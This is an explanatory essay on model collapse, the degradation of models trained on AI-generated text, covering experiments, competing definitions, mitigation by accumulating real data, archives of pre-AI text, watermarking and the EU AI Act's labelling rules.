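Even a large sample can miss the rarest words. A word expected to occur once has a 37% chance of being absent, however large the sample. A larger training set only lowers the frequency at which words become this vulnerable. Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare cases "early model collapse". They call the later convergence on a distribution unlike the original, often with little variance, "late model collapse". They consider early collapse a fairness issue because improbable events are often relevant to marginalised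 groups.

Unlike word counters, real language models give some probability to sentences that never occurred in their training data, so a lost phrase can come back. But without examples, a model has little basis for estimating how common the phrase should be or whether an obscure fact is true.

### The experiment with a small language model

Shumailov and colleagues also tested language models, in what became the best-known demonstration of collapse. They fine-tuned OPT-125M, a Meta model with 125 million parameters, which was small even then, on wikitext2, a collection of human-written Wikipedia text. Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model.

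The researchers cut the text into blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had the model continue each block for another 64. They fine-tuned the next model on the resulting artificial dataset, which was as large as the original. They continued this process to generation 9 and repeated the whole experiment five times with different random seeds.

They measured performance by perplexity on real Wikipedia text. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones, so lower is better. OPT-125M scored 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on the real data. Training later generations only on generated text then raised perplexity by 20 to 28 points. These later models were worse than the first fine-tuned model, but still much better at predicting Wikipedia text than the model without fine-tuning.

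In another version of the experiment, each generation's training data included a random 10% of the original human text, and performance fell only slightly. The models in that version also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of keeping the human text.

Later models produced more and more sequences to which the first model assigned a high probability, which fits the loss of rare cases. They also produced some text that the first model would almost never have generated. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the generation 9 model continued with a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Such repetition is a common fault of small models, so the researchers tried penalising it, but perplexity roughly doubled compared with the original experiment.

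This is good evidence that errors can build up in a language model within a few generations, but not that the process ends in total collapse. *The Curse of Recursion* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, says the fine-tuned models showed "only early signs" of collapse. The researchers generated text by beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing one at random. That favours common phrasing and may have sped up the loss of variety.

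### Choosing the best outputs

Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, studied the effect of such choices on models that generated faces or handwritten digits, training new models from scratch in each generation. When each generation trained only on images drawn at random from the output of earlier generations, quality and variety fell within five generations. The faces developed a cross-hatched pattern that grew stronger with each generation, and the digits were illegible by generation 10.

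People usually publish the best-looking images rather than a random selection. Many image generators also have a setting that makes pictures more polished and typical but less varied. When Alemohammad and colleagues used that setting, quality held up, but variety fell faster than it did without the setting.

Selection also removes the protection that large samples give against collapse. In their bell-curve version, each generation draws from a curve whose variance has been cut to a fraction λ. If λ = 0.8, an average of 0.8^10, or 11%, of the original variance is left after ten generations, whether each sample contains a hundred numbers or a billion. The slow rates that Suresh and colleagues calculated therefore apply to faithful random samples, and much of the AI material on the web is not a faithful sample of what models can produce.

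### Models that train on each other's output

The web contains output from many models, so a new model is likely to train on its competitors' text as well as its own. In *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) imagine several companies that share a public dataset, such as a web archive, and each have a private dataset of real material, such as maths problems. In every generation, all the models generate data that becomes public, and each company updates its model on a mixture of this shared output and the real data it began with.

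Vu and colleagues' theory covers linear regression, where a model predicts a number by adding up weighted features. Suppose one company's data shows how rent depends on floor area but has no information about location, and another company's data covers location but not floor area. Each starts with a biased estimate of whatever its own data lacks. The researchers prove that under certain conditions the bias shrinks to zero for every company, even though none of them shares its private data, because the generated data carries the missing information from one model to another.

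If some of the training data is real and the datasets cover similar enough features, the random error of the estimates settles at a fixed level. If all the training data is generated, as in the harshest version of the loop, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. In a calculated example with four models, overall results were best when half the training data was generated and the real half was split evenly between public and private data.

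They then fine-tuned pairs of language models, one with science questions as its private data and the other with school maths problems. The public data was a collection of books. The results below are losses for Llama 3.2 models with 3 billion parameters after eight generations. Loss measures prediction error, so lower is better.

| Generated share of the training data | Science model on science | Maths model on maths | Science model on maths | Maths model on science |
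|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2.4 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| None | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| Half | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| All | 2.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 |

When half the training data was generated, each model became much better at the other's subject and did as well at its own as it would have with only real data. When all the data was generated, the models still improved at each other's subjects but got worse at their own. Experiments with two smaller models, and with three models at once, gave broadly similar results.

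Text from the web would probably help a model less than the shared text in this experiment did. The models wrote the shared text in response to prompts from the private datasets, so it was closely related to the tests. Few web pages would fill a particular model's gaps so well. However, Vu and colleagues assume that all newly collected data is generated, whereas a real web crawl also includes new human text.

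Training on shared output also made the models more alike. In a 15-generation experiment with Llama models, Vu and colleagues scored how similar the two models' answers were, up to a maximum of 1. For science prompts, the score rose from 0.73 to 0.88 when half the data was generated, but fell to 0.70 when none was. For maths prompts, it rose from 0.88 to 0.93 with generated data and fell to 0.79 without it. Some of this convergence is harmless, since two models that can both solve a maths problem will give similar answers. Similarity also rose from 0.50 to 0.64 on the public book data, where neither model had special knowledge to pass on, but most of that rise also happened without generated data, because both models kept training on the same books.

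Whether a model collapses can also depend on where its sources get their data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks in which some models learn from others. A model that trains entirely on another model's output need not collapse if that other model draws only on stable sources, but it does collapse if an unstable source feeds into its training. So the share of generated text in a dataset is not enough to predict collapse. A developer who collects unlabelled text from the web also can't trace the training data of any models that produced it.

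### What counts as collapse

Researchers do not agree on what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues examined 28 papers and found eight definitions, some of which conflict. In the table, "error" means average error on real data.

| Definition | What happens to later models | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic rise in error | They become far worse, though papers often leave "far" undefined | No clear case among the experiments above |
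| Any rise in error | They do worse than a model trained only on real data | OPT-125M on Wikipedia text; the face and digit models |
| Unlimited rise in error | Their error keeps growing without bound | The bell curve with the n − 1 correction, averaged over runs |
| Vanishing variance | Their outputs become nearly identical | The bell curve, with or without the correction |
| Changed scaling law | Extra data no longer improves them at the usual rate | None of the experiments above tested this |
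| Lost or merged types | Distinct kinds of output disappear or blur together | Handwritten digits that merge into one cluster |
| Lost rare cases | Unusual outputs disappear | The word with probability 0.001 |
| Invented data | They produce things foreign to the real data | The stranger passages from OPT-125M |

The same experiment can count as collapse under one definition but not another. Alemohammad and colleagues ran a version of their face experiment that kept the original photographs in the training data. The distance between generated and real images doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the models had become worse. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same graph in 2024 that the models had avoided collapse, because the error had stopped growing.

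Shumailov and colleagues' own results fall under several definitions of collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues note that in the 2023 version of the OPT-125M experiment, perplexity rose at first, then fell and settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. The result counts as collapse under the "invented data" definition, because later models produced text that the first one never would. Schaeffer and colleagues would not call it an unlimited rise in error, a merging of types or a loss of rare cases.

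For the bell curve, dividing by n or by n − 1 when estimating the variance can determine whether the expected error has an upper limit. Shumailov and colleagues proved that with n − 1 the expected squared distance between the fitted curve and the original grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues trace this to the centre of the curve, which shifts a little at random in each generation. With n − 1, the squared shift averages σ²/n, so after k generations the expected squared drift is kσ²/n, which has no upper bound. With n, the shifts shrink along with the variance, and the expected squared drift never exceeds σ². The variance vanishes in both cases.

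Even that unlimited rise appears only in the average over many runs. Suresh and colleagues proved that in any single run the centre eventually settles at a finite value, so a few extreme runs must account for the growing average. A developer with one sequence of models would see the models narrow around a point somewhat off-centre rather than drift away for ever.

None of the eight definitions covers the convergence that Vu and colleagues observed. Their two models could grow more alike while each kept its own variety and got better at the other's subject, and testing either model alone would not reveal the convergence.

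## What prevents collapse, and whether it has been seen in practice

Collapse is fastest when each generation's output replaces all earlier training data. On the web, though, new pages are added alongside old ones, so the next model can still train on an encyclopedia article from 2015. How much the old data protects against collapse depends on what kind of errors models make and how much data developers can train on.

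### Replacing data or adding to it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two arrangements in linear regression, where they could calculate the errors exactly. The data follow a true rule that links d features to a number, plus random noise with variance σ². A first model learns the rule from T real examples, and its expected squared error is

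E₁ = σ²d / (T − d − 1)

This model then produces T new examples by applying its slightly wrong rule to the same features and adding fresh noise. If these examples replace the real ones, the next model has the first model's error, E₁, plus a new error of the same size. After n generations the error is n × E₁.

If the new examples join the old ones instead, each batch matters less than the one before. The second batch makes up half of the data when it arrives, the third makes up a third, and the i-th makes up 1/i. Its noise therefore moves the fitted rule only 1/i as far, which adds 1/i² as much squared error:

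error after n generations = E₁ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

However many generations there are, the sum stays below π²/6, or about 1.64. The table compares the tenth model's error with the first model's.

| What the tenth model trains on | Error relative to the first model |
|---|---|
| One batch, all from the ninth model | 10 |
| Ten batches, all from the ninth model | 2.9 |
| One real batch and nine generated ones | 1.55 |
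| Ten real batches | 0.1 |

In the second row, each generation's dataset is one batch larger than the last but contains no real data. The error grows more slowly than with a single batch but never stops growing, so a larger dataset is no substitute for keeping the real examples.

The last row applies the same mathematics to ten batches of real data. The model trained on accumulated data, in the third row, has ten times as many examples as the first model and still does worse, while ten real batches would have made its error about 15 times smaller. Accumulation prevents collapse in the sense that the error stays below a fixed limit, but a developer who checked only for that would overlook the improvement that more human data would have brought.

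Gerstgrasser and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters, which they trained from scratch on short children's stories. Prediction error rose when each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, but stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated. However, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the stories used as "real" data, so the experiment shows the value of keeping the original data, not of human writing in particular.

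Their other experiments used models that generate the three-dimensional shapes of drug molecules and models that generate faces. Over eight generations, accumulation kept the error of the molecule models roughly constant. With replacement, most of the damage came in the first generation that trained on generated shapes. The face models with replacement eventually produced practically the same face every time. With accumulation, their error still rose, but much more slowly. The faces kept their main differences but lost details such as glasses, so rare cases can disappear even if nobody deletes any data.

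Accumulation also rescues the bell curve that narrows when each generation draws a fresh sample. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, proved that if n numbers join the data in each generation, the average variance settles at

σ² × sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

With n = 100, this is 98.4% of the original variance. With replacement, a typical run loses nearly all of its variance within 1,000 generations. Kazdan and colleagues also fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and again found collapse with replacement but not with accumulation.

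### When more data stops helping

A model can avoid getting worse and still fail to get better. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, studied what happens when a dataset grows while a fixed share of it is synthetic data, meaning training data that a model produced. They also used linear regression, but their synthetic examples follow a wrong rule. With n examples in total and a synthetic share p, the error on real data is approximately

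σ²d/n + p²c²

where c² is the average squared gap between what the wrong rule and the true rule predict. The fitted model ends up a fraction p of the way from the true rule to the wrong one, which is why p appears squared. More data shrinks the first term towards zero but leaves the second as it is, so the error has a floor.

The abstract gives 1% as an example of a share that can cause this, and *Context Collapse* cites 0.1%. But the formula has no threshold. Any fixed share creates a floor, and a small share creates a very low one. The next table shows the error for 100 features, with σ² and c² both equal to 1.

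| Examples | No synthetic data | 1% synthetic | 10% synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0101 | 0.0200 |
| 1 million | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0101 |
| 100 million | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.0100 |

With 10% synthetic data, going from a million examples to a hundred million barely reduces the error. With 1%, the synthetic data makes hardly any difference at 10,000 examples but doubles the error at a million. The claim that "even 1% causes collapse" is therefore true in the limit of very large datasets, but it is little help in predicting how bad a model will be at a given dataset size.

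Giving synthetic examples less weight does not remove the floor in this setting. As the dataset grows, the best weight for them approaches zero, which amounts to discarding them. A developer can do that only after identifying which examples are synthetic.

Dohmatob and colleagues saw the predicted plateau in small networks that learned to recognise handwritten digits. Their evidence from language models is weaker. When they trained a small version of GPT-2 on simple stories mixed with imitations by a model of the same size, moderate amounts of imitation slowed the improvement from more data. They expected a plateau eventually but observed only the slowdown. Here too, a language model had written the original stories.

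The two regression results are compatible because they assume different kinds of error and describe different kinds of growth. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' version, the models get the rule right on average and err only because their samples are finite, so larger batches could make the errors arbitrarily small. In Dohmatob and colleagues' version, the wrong rule stays equally wrong however much data there is. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result describes what happens over generations when the batch size is fixed, while Dohmatob and colleagues' describes what happens as the dataset grows when the synthetic share is fixed.

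AI text on the web probably contains both kinds of error. Some of the error is due to chance, but chatbots also differ from people in ways that larger samples would not correct, such as using certain words more often. This supports Dohmatob and colleagues' assumption. But nobody has measured c² for the web, so the floor could be far below the error of today's models.

Accumulation is also not guaranteed to prevent collapse. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) extends the reassuring result to many kinds of model fitted by maximum likelihood, even as the real share of the data shrinks towards zero. But it constructs artificial cases in which a method that works well on real data collapses almost immediately on accumulated data.

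### Training on a sample of everything

Training on all accumulated data takes more compute with every generation. Kazdan and colleagues therefore tested a compromise in which all the data stay in a pool, but each model trains on a random sample of fixed size. If every generation adds as much data as the original dataset contained, only a tenth of the tenth model's sample is real data.

In five settings, including small language models, the error on real data rose faster than with full accumulation but more slowly than with replacement. It usually levelled off, but at a higher level than with full accumulation. Vu and colleagues consider this approach the closest match to what AI companies do. The second general-purpose version of Microsoft's Phi, for example, was trained on the same code, forum posts and synthetic textbooks as the first, plus filtered web pages. Since about 2023, most companies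 have stopped publishing such details.

Kazdan and colleagues also found that a little synthetic data lowers the error when real data are scarce, whereas any amount raises it when real data are plentiful. Dohmatob and colleagues' formula shows why this can happen. Suppose the synthetic rule is fairly good, with c² = 0.01, and a developer with 100 features adds one synthetic example for each real one. With 10,000 real examples, the error falls from 0.01 to 0.0075, because the extra examples average out some noise. With a million real examples, there is little noise to remove, and the error rises from 0.0001 to about 0.0026.

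These multi-generation set-ups are pessimistic in the same way as Vu and colleagues' experiments, because they allow no new human data after the start.

### Checking what goes in

Developers can also check generated material before they train on it, by running programs against tests, putting proofs through a proof checker, or asking people which of two answers is better. Each check adds information that was not in the model's output. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) argues that selecting data this way can prevent collapse and analyses when this works.

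The check does not have to be perfect. Suppose a model answers 1,000 maths problems and gets 600 right, and a check passes 95% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. The developer keeps 570 right answers and 40 wrong ones, so the share of errors falls from 40% to under 7%. But the data now contain few of the problems the model could not solve, which are the ones it most needed to learn from. Selection can remove rare cases along with errors, much as Alemohammad and colleagues' image models lost variety when the researchers chose the best-looking faces.

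*Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that errors grow exponentially when models train repeatedly on model output without enough real data, and that a model can prevent this growth by checking its own output. A model can plausibly recognise some mistakes it could not avoid making, as people do when they proofread. But it would still need outside information to learn about an event that is missing from its data.

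*When Does Generating More Help?* (2026) compared three ways to build a training set of fixed size in physics and maths: adding new real questions, generating more answers to questions already in the set, or having a model make up new questions from the existing ones. New real questions worked best, although in maths their advantage appeared only in larger training sets. For the same number of examples, generating more answers to the real questions worked better than adding made-up questions, which had seemed to help only because they increased the number of examples.

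### The "simple fix" of 2026

Tom's Guide's *AI is destroying itself with 'data cannibalism'* reported that researchers had prevented collapse every time by mixing in a single real data point. The study is *Lost in Retraining* by Jangjoo and colleagues, published in *Physical Review Letters* in May 2026. Its main results are about exponential families such as the bell curve, not chatbots.

Preventing collapse requires one outside data point in every round of retraining, not one in total. Without these points, a model's random errors accumulate until it reaches a state it cannot leave, such as producing only one kind of output. Each outside point moves the model slightly back towards reality. This correction is smaller when a round contains more generated points, but so are the random errors, so the balance between them is the same with a thousand generated points per round or a million.

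A model that avoids collapse may still be inaccurate. One of the study's examples is a Poisson distribution, which describes counts such as the number of emails that arrive in an hour. If the true average is 8 and the model is trained only on its own output, it eventually predicts zero emails forever. If each round of training also includes one real count, the study's formula implies that the model's estimate of the average will vary around 8 with a standard deviation of 2. That is as accurate as averaging two real counts, even if the first model was trained on a million.

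Building a preference for certain parameter values into the training method can also prevent collapse in some models, though the preference that Jangjoo and colleagues tried for the email-type counts did not. *Stopping AI Model Collapse and Data Cannibalism* (Scientific Frontline, 2026) reports that the team found a similar benefit from outside data in restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple type of neural network, and hopes to test larger networks next. The lesson for language models is that a steady supply of real data can matter even when it is a very small share of the total.

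### Mixing human and AI text on purpose

Experiments on pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, are closer to practice. In *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues pretrained models on mixtures with different amounts of synthetic data, and the models trained on more of it did worse.

*Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) reached a more favourable result with a different kind of synthetic text, existing documents rewritten by a language model. The researchers varied the share of rewrites in the training data and predicted from smaller runs that a model trained with 10²² arithmetic operations would have the lowest prediction error with 32% rewrites. When they trained models at that scale, the one with 32% rewrites did better on most benchmarks than the one with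 none. The rewrites also helped the new model outperform the one that wrote them.

The best share differed between tasks and rose with the budget. The rise is consistent with the fact that producing rewrites makes up a smaller part of a developer's total cost when the model being trained is bigger.

A rewrite can keep most of the information in its source, so it may do far less harm than text a model makes up from a one-line prompt. The web contains both, in unknown proportions. The developers in these experiments also knew which documents were synthetic and could choose the share, whereas anyone who crawls the web gets whatever is there. The results show that AI text can help or hurt depending on how people make it, but we can't tell from them which effect is larger on the web.

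### Falling loss in deployed models

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) reports OpenAI's measurements, which show its new models getting better at predicting text. If AI text on the web were causing severe collapse, the companies that train on web data should have noticed their new models getting worse at this.

The measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, which is the logarithm of the perplexity that Shumailov and colleagues used. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These scores correspond to typical probabilities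 of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the scores of 13 OpenAI models for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, then published Anthropic's curve, which also falls over time.

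AI text on the web can't have imposed a fixed limit on loss at the level of the slow years, because it kept spreading in 2026, when loss fell fastest. Those years could still be mistaken for the floor that Dohmatob and colleagues predict, since AI text was spreading then too and progress was slight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, instead explains the pattern by OpenAI's failure to scale up pretraining for two years, after which it could apply two years of research at once.

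The curve's direction is more certain than its exact shape. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens, which may affect the scores, and that the test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested the shape could be an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

For model collapse, the choice of test text matters more. OpenAI tests its models on code from its own codebase, which it keeps out of the training data. Programmers at an AI company are likely to use AI, so some of this code may be AI-written. OpenAI tests all 13 models on the same code, so a growing AI share in its codebase cannot by itself make newer models look better. But newer models were probably trained on more AI-written code, which could make them better specifically at predicting AI-written code.

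Suppose half of the test code were AI-written. An overall fall from 0.90 to 0.76 could then combine a small improvement on human code, from 0.95 to 0.90, with a large one on AI code, from 0.85 to 0.62. Worse, a model could lose accuracy on human code and still get a better overall score. Each published score is an average over the whole test set, so readers cannot use it to rule this out. OpenAI could check by scoring its models separately on code that its programmers wrote before AI assistants existed.

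Even if people had written the entire test set, falling loss would show only that the companies' changes, including more computing power, better methods and different data, improved the models overall. AI text on the web could still have slowed this progress considerably. In the regression with 10% synthetic data, going from 10,000 to a million examples roughly halved the error, whereas the same increase in purely real data cut it by 99%.

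### The web that AI never touched

Measuring how AI text affects models would take two training runs that differ only in whether their data includes AI text. One would use the web of 2026, and the other would use the web as it would have been in 2026 if nobody had used AI to write. The second web does not exist, and each substitute for it changes something besides the AI text.

Comparing a model trained on a 2021 crawl with one trained on a 2026 crawl would not isolate the effect of AI text, because the newer crawl also covers five more years of events and software and has a different mix of websites. Even if the 2026 model did better, AI text might have held it back.

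Removing AI text from the 2026 crawl would keep the date the same, but a detector would miss some of it and discard human pages that resemble it. The cleaned dataset would also be smaller and contain different topics. Adding AI text to the 2021 crawl gives the cleanest experiment, because the developer knows exactly what was added. But it measures only the effect of that text, not of the pages people chose to publish after reading, editing or ignoring a chatbot's output.

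None of these comparisons can recover what people would have written without AI. A programmer who asks a chatbot about an error message may never post the question on a forum, so nobody answers it there. No crawl contains that unwritten page, so filtering cannot recover it.

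## Archives, origin labels and access to human-made data

Pages that people wrote before chatbots existed remain available as long as somebody keeps them. In 2023 John Graham-Cumming, then chief technology officer of the internet company Cloudflare, set up lowbackgroundsteel.ai, a website that lists collections of text, pictures and code from before AI output became common. The collections are stored elsewhere and include a copy of Wikipedia from August 2022, Project Gutenberg's out-of-copyright books, and the Arctic Code Vault, for which the code-hosting company GitHub copied public software projects in February 2020 and stored them on film in a disused coal mine on Svalbard.

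The safe cutoff date depends on the material. August 2022 is early enough for an encyclopedia but too late for software, because GitHub began offering programmers its AI assistant Copilot in 2021. Some older text was also machine-generated. In 2002 a bot added tens of thousands of articles about American towns to Wikipedia by filling census figures into a template. Those articles don't matter when measuring what chatbots changed, but anyone who wants only human prose has to exclude them.

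The Internet Archive tries to preserve the web as it is, so it saves AI-written pages along with everything else. Dolezal and colleagues used it to track the spread of AI text, but anyone who wants human text from it has to select by date.

Even a complete archive shows only what people wrote in the past, not what they would write now without AI. If school essays from 2026 contained fewer rare words than essays from 2019, chatbots could be the cause, but so could the pandemic's effect on schooling or a new syllabus. The archive supplies Y(0) for 2019, but the missing counterfactual is Y(0) for 2026. The surplus-word studies partly address this by extending earlier trends, but no trend from before 2022 can show how people would write about subjects that did not exist yet.

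### Proving that a file is old

Selecting by date works only if the dates are right. Burden, Chiodo and colleagues warn that date stamps are easy to change in *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, an article for the digest of the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology. Git, the system most programmers use to record changes to code, accepts whatever date the programmer's computer supplies. Dates can also mislead without anyone intending to deceive, for example if a publisher has a chatbot rewrite an article from 2018 and leaves the old date at the top.

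A cryptographic timestamp is much harder to fake. The owner of a file runs it through a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing one comma produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that produces the same string. The owner sends the string to a timestamping service, which adds the current time and signs both with a secret key. Anyone who has the file can later recalculate the string and check the signature. An owner who doesn't want to rely on a service can publish the string where nobody can alter it, such as in a printed newspaper. To cover a whole archive with one string, the owner can hash every file and then hash the list of results.

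The timestamp proves that the file existed by a certain date, but not that a person wrote it. It also can't be backdated. Someone who finds an unstamped essay from 2021 on an old disk and stamps it in 2026 can prove only that it existed by 2026. For older material, researchers depend on whatever evidence people left at the time, such as printed copies, published hashes or a sealed vault.

Timestamping today's text may still be worth the small effort. Burden and colleagues suggest that data from 2024 might be clean enough for training, and better tools may one day remove the fairly crude AI text of that year. If so, people in 2036 may want to know which files existed in 2026.

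### Models that stop at a date

Developers can also train a model only on text from before a cutoff. In 2025 Göttlich, Loibner and colleagues announced Ranke-4B, a family of 4-billion-parameter models trained from scratch on 80 billion tokens of historical text, with cutoffs at 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. An ordinary chatbot is a poor guide to what Europeans expected in 1913, because its training data cover the war that followed. The 1913 version should lack that hindsight, though it reflects only people whose writing was printed and later digitized by a library.

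He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, trained models with training-data cutoffs in each year from 1999 to 2024 and used them to predict share returns from financial news. Trading on their predictions worked about as well as trading on those of a much larger Llama model, whose training data might have revealed what happened next. Hindsight therefore seems to have given the larger model little advantage in that task.

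A model whose training data ends in 2021 could likewise serve as a control for questions about AI text. Suppose a new model overuses "meticulous", and its developers suspect the chatbot prose in its training data. If a 2021 model with the same design and the same later fine-tuning overuses the word just as much, the web's chatbot prose is probably not the cause. Researchers could also measure how well the 2021 model predicts human writing produced under supervision in each later year. A decline would show that human writing had moved away from the older patterns, but not that AI had caused the change.

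Later text gets into these models in several ways. A scanned novel from 1905 may come with a foreword from 1998, and a web page may have changed since its publication date. If one token in 10,000 were too recent, an 80-billion-token collection would contain 8 million such tokens, or about 60 novels' worth. Fine-tuning can also introduce later text, because developers often turn a text predictor into a chatbot by training it on example conversations that a current model wrote.

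An obvious test is to ask the model about later events. A correct answer that could not have been a guess reveals a leak, but a wrong answer does not prove that the data were clean. For a 2021 model, a leak of chatbot style is more worrying, and questions about events would not detect it.

### Marking AI text as it is made

Another approach is to label AI text and treat the rest as potentially human. A statistical watermark can label text by hiding a pattern in a model's choice of words. According to the Free Press Journal, Anthropic's version uses a secret key to choose between equally natural wordings and adds no hidden characters.

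Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) described a simple scheme of this kind in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Before the model chooses a token, a program combines the secret key with the preceding token to divide the vocabulary at random into a "green" part and a "red" part, here taken to be equal halves. It then makes the green tokens slightly more probable. The division changes at every step, so no word is always green. A checker who has the key can repeat the divisions and count the green tokens. In a text of T tokens, of which G are green, the test score is

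z = (G − T/2) / (√T / 2)

Unmarked text is about half green and scores close to 0. Suppose the watermark raises the green share to 60%. A marked text of 200 tokens has about 120 green ones and scores 2.8, which unmarked text would reach by chance about once in 400 times. With 1,000 tokens the score is 6.3, which unmarked text would reach less than once in a billion times. If someone rewrites half of the longer text, its score drops to 3.2, which unmarked text would reach about once in 1,200 times. So a watermark can survive copying and some editing, as CyberInsider notes of Anthropic's, but it is harder to detect in short or heavily rewritten texts.

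Unlike a detector's, the watermark check's false positive rate depends on the random divisions of the vocabulary, not on how people write. If people pick up a chatbot's favourite words, the check will not flag more of their writing, because those words are green only about half the time. Watermarks therefore offer a way to count some AI text without an AI-free baseline.

Pictures, recordings and formatted documents can carry a signed content credential. The program that makes the file writes a short record of the file's origin, for example that an AI system generated it and when. The program then adds a hash of the file's contents to the record and signs the record with a secret key. A certificate links that key to a company. To check the credential, software recalculates the hash and verifies the signature, which reveals any change to the contents or the record. The usual standard is C2PA,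 which Anthropic uses for files that Claude generates.

Some cameras attach a signed credential to their photographs in the same way, which gives positive evidence of origin instead of relying on the absence of an AI label. The credential shows only that a camera took the picture, which could be a photograph of an AI-generated image on a screen. Anyone can remove the credential by taking a screenshot. Plain text has no place to store a credential, so it needs a watermark instead.

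### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a form that software can read. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, and Jarovsky (2026) confirms in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that this deadline has passed. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

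The exceptions are important for anyone trying to sort human text from AI text. The table follows the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which do not bind courts.

| Output | Must the provider mark it? |
|---|---|
| An article that a chatbot writes from a prompt | Yes |
| An AI summary, or a rewrite that changes style, structure and meaning | Yes |
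| An AI translation of a human text | No |
| A human text after AI has corrected the grammar | No |
| Source code, including comments | No |
| Single words and image captions | No |
| Anything generated before 2 August 2026 | No |

Publishers have a separate duty to tell readers when text on matters of public interest is AI-generated. This duty does not apply if somebody has properly reviewed the text and a person or company takes editorial responsibility for it, so a newspaper that meets both conditions can print an AI-written article without a visible label.

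The technical details are in the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), which providers can follow to show that they comply. It requires a watermark in plain text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words. The European Commission's list of 18 November has 103 signatories to the part for providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on it, though the law still applies to systems they offer in the EU. China has required labels on AI-generated content, including text, since September 2025, whereas California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg.

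An unmarked text may therefore come from a person, an older model, a translation tool, a model that people run on their own computers without a watermark, or a chatbot whose output somebody reworded. An expert whom Information Age interviewed expects users who want to hide their use of AI to edit the text or switch to models that don't mark it. Someone collecting human writing would most like to exclude these disguised texts.

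A mark does not prove that AI wrote a text either. Axios's *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press release that a person drafted and Claude only tidied or translated could carry one. The law does not require a mark in those cases, so another provider might leave the same press release unmarked. Counts of marked text will then depend partly on which company's chatbot people use for editing.

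Researchers can still estimate a minimum share of AI-processed text by counting marks across many pages. If 20% of new pages had a detectable mark and false positives were negligible, at least 20% would contain AI-processed text. The full share depends on what fraction of AI text has a detectable mark, which nobody yet knows. It would be 25% if four-fifths did and 40% if only half did.

Access to the checking tools should improve. Under the code, companies may keep their text-watermark checkers from the general public, because the results can mislead, but they must give independent researchers free access with no limit on volume. At present, checking for a company's marks requires that company's own checker. Signatories must make their checkers work together by 2 February 2027, for example through a shared service (Freshfields, *EU AI Act Unpacked #33*, 2026). After that, a web-page survey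 like Pew's could look for many companies' watermarks at once.

### Watching people write

The most reliable new human text comes from people who write under supervision in a room without phones or chatbots. Keystrokes recorded at home are weaker evidence that a person composed the text, since someone can retype a chatbot's answer from another screen.

Paying people to write under supervision is affordable for measurement but not for training AI models. If writers earn $20 an hour and produce 500 words in that time, 3,000 texts of that length would cost $60,000 in pay, plus rooms and supervisors. That many texts would be enough for a useful yearly check of detectors' false positive rates. A billion words would cost $40 million in pay alone, and a trillion, still fewer than large models train on, would cost $40 billion.

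Students already write under supervision in exams every year. An exam board that kept its scripts from before 2022 could compare them with new answers to similar questions, which would avoid much of the cost. Exam prose is hurried, though, and is weak evidence of how people write emails or reports.

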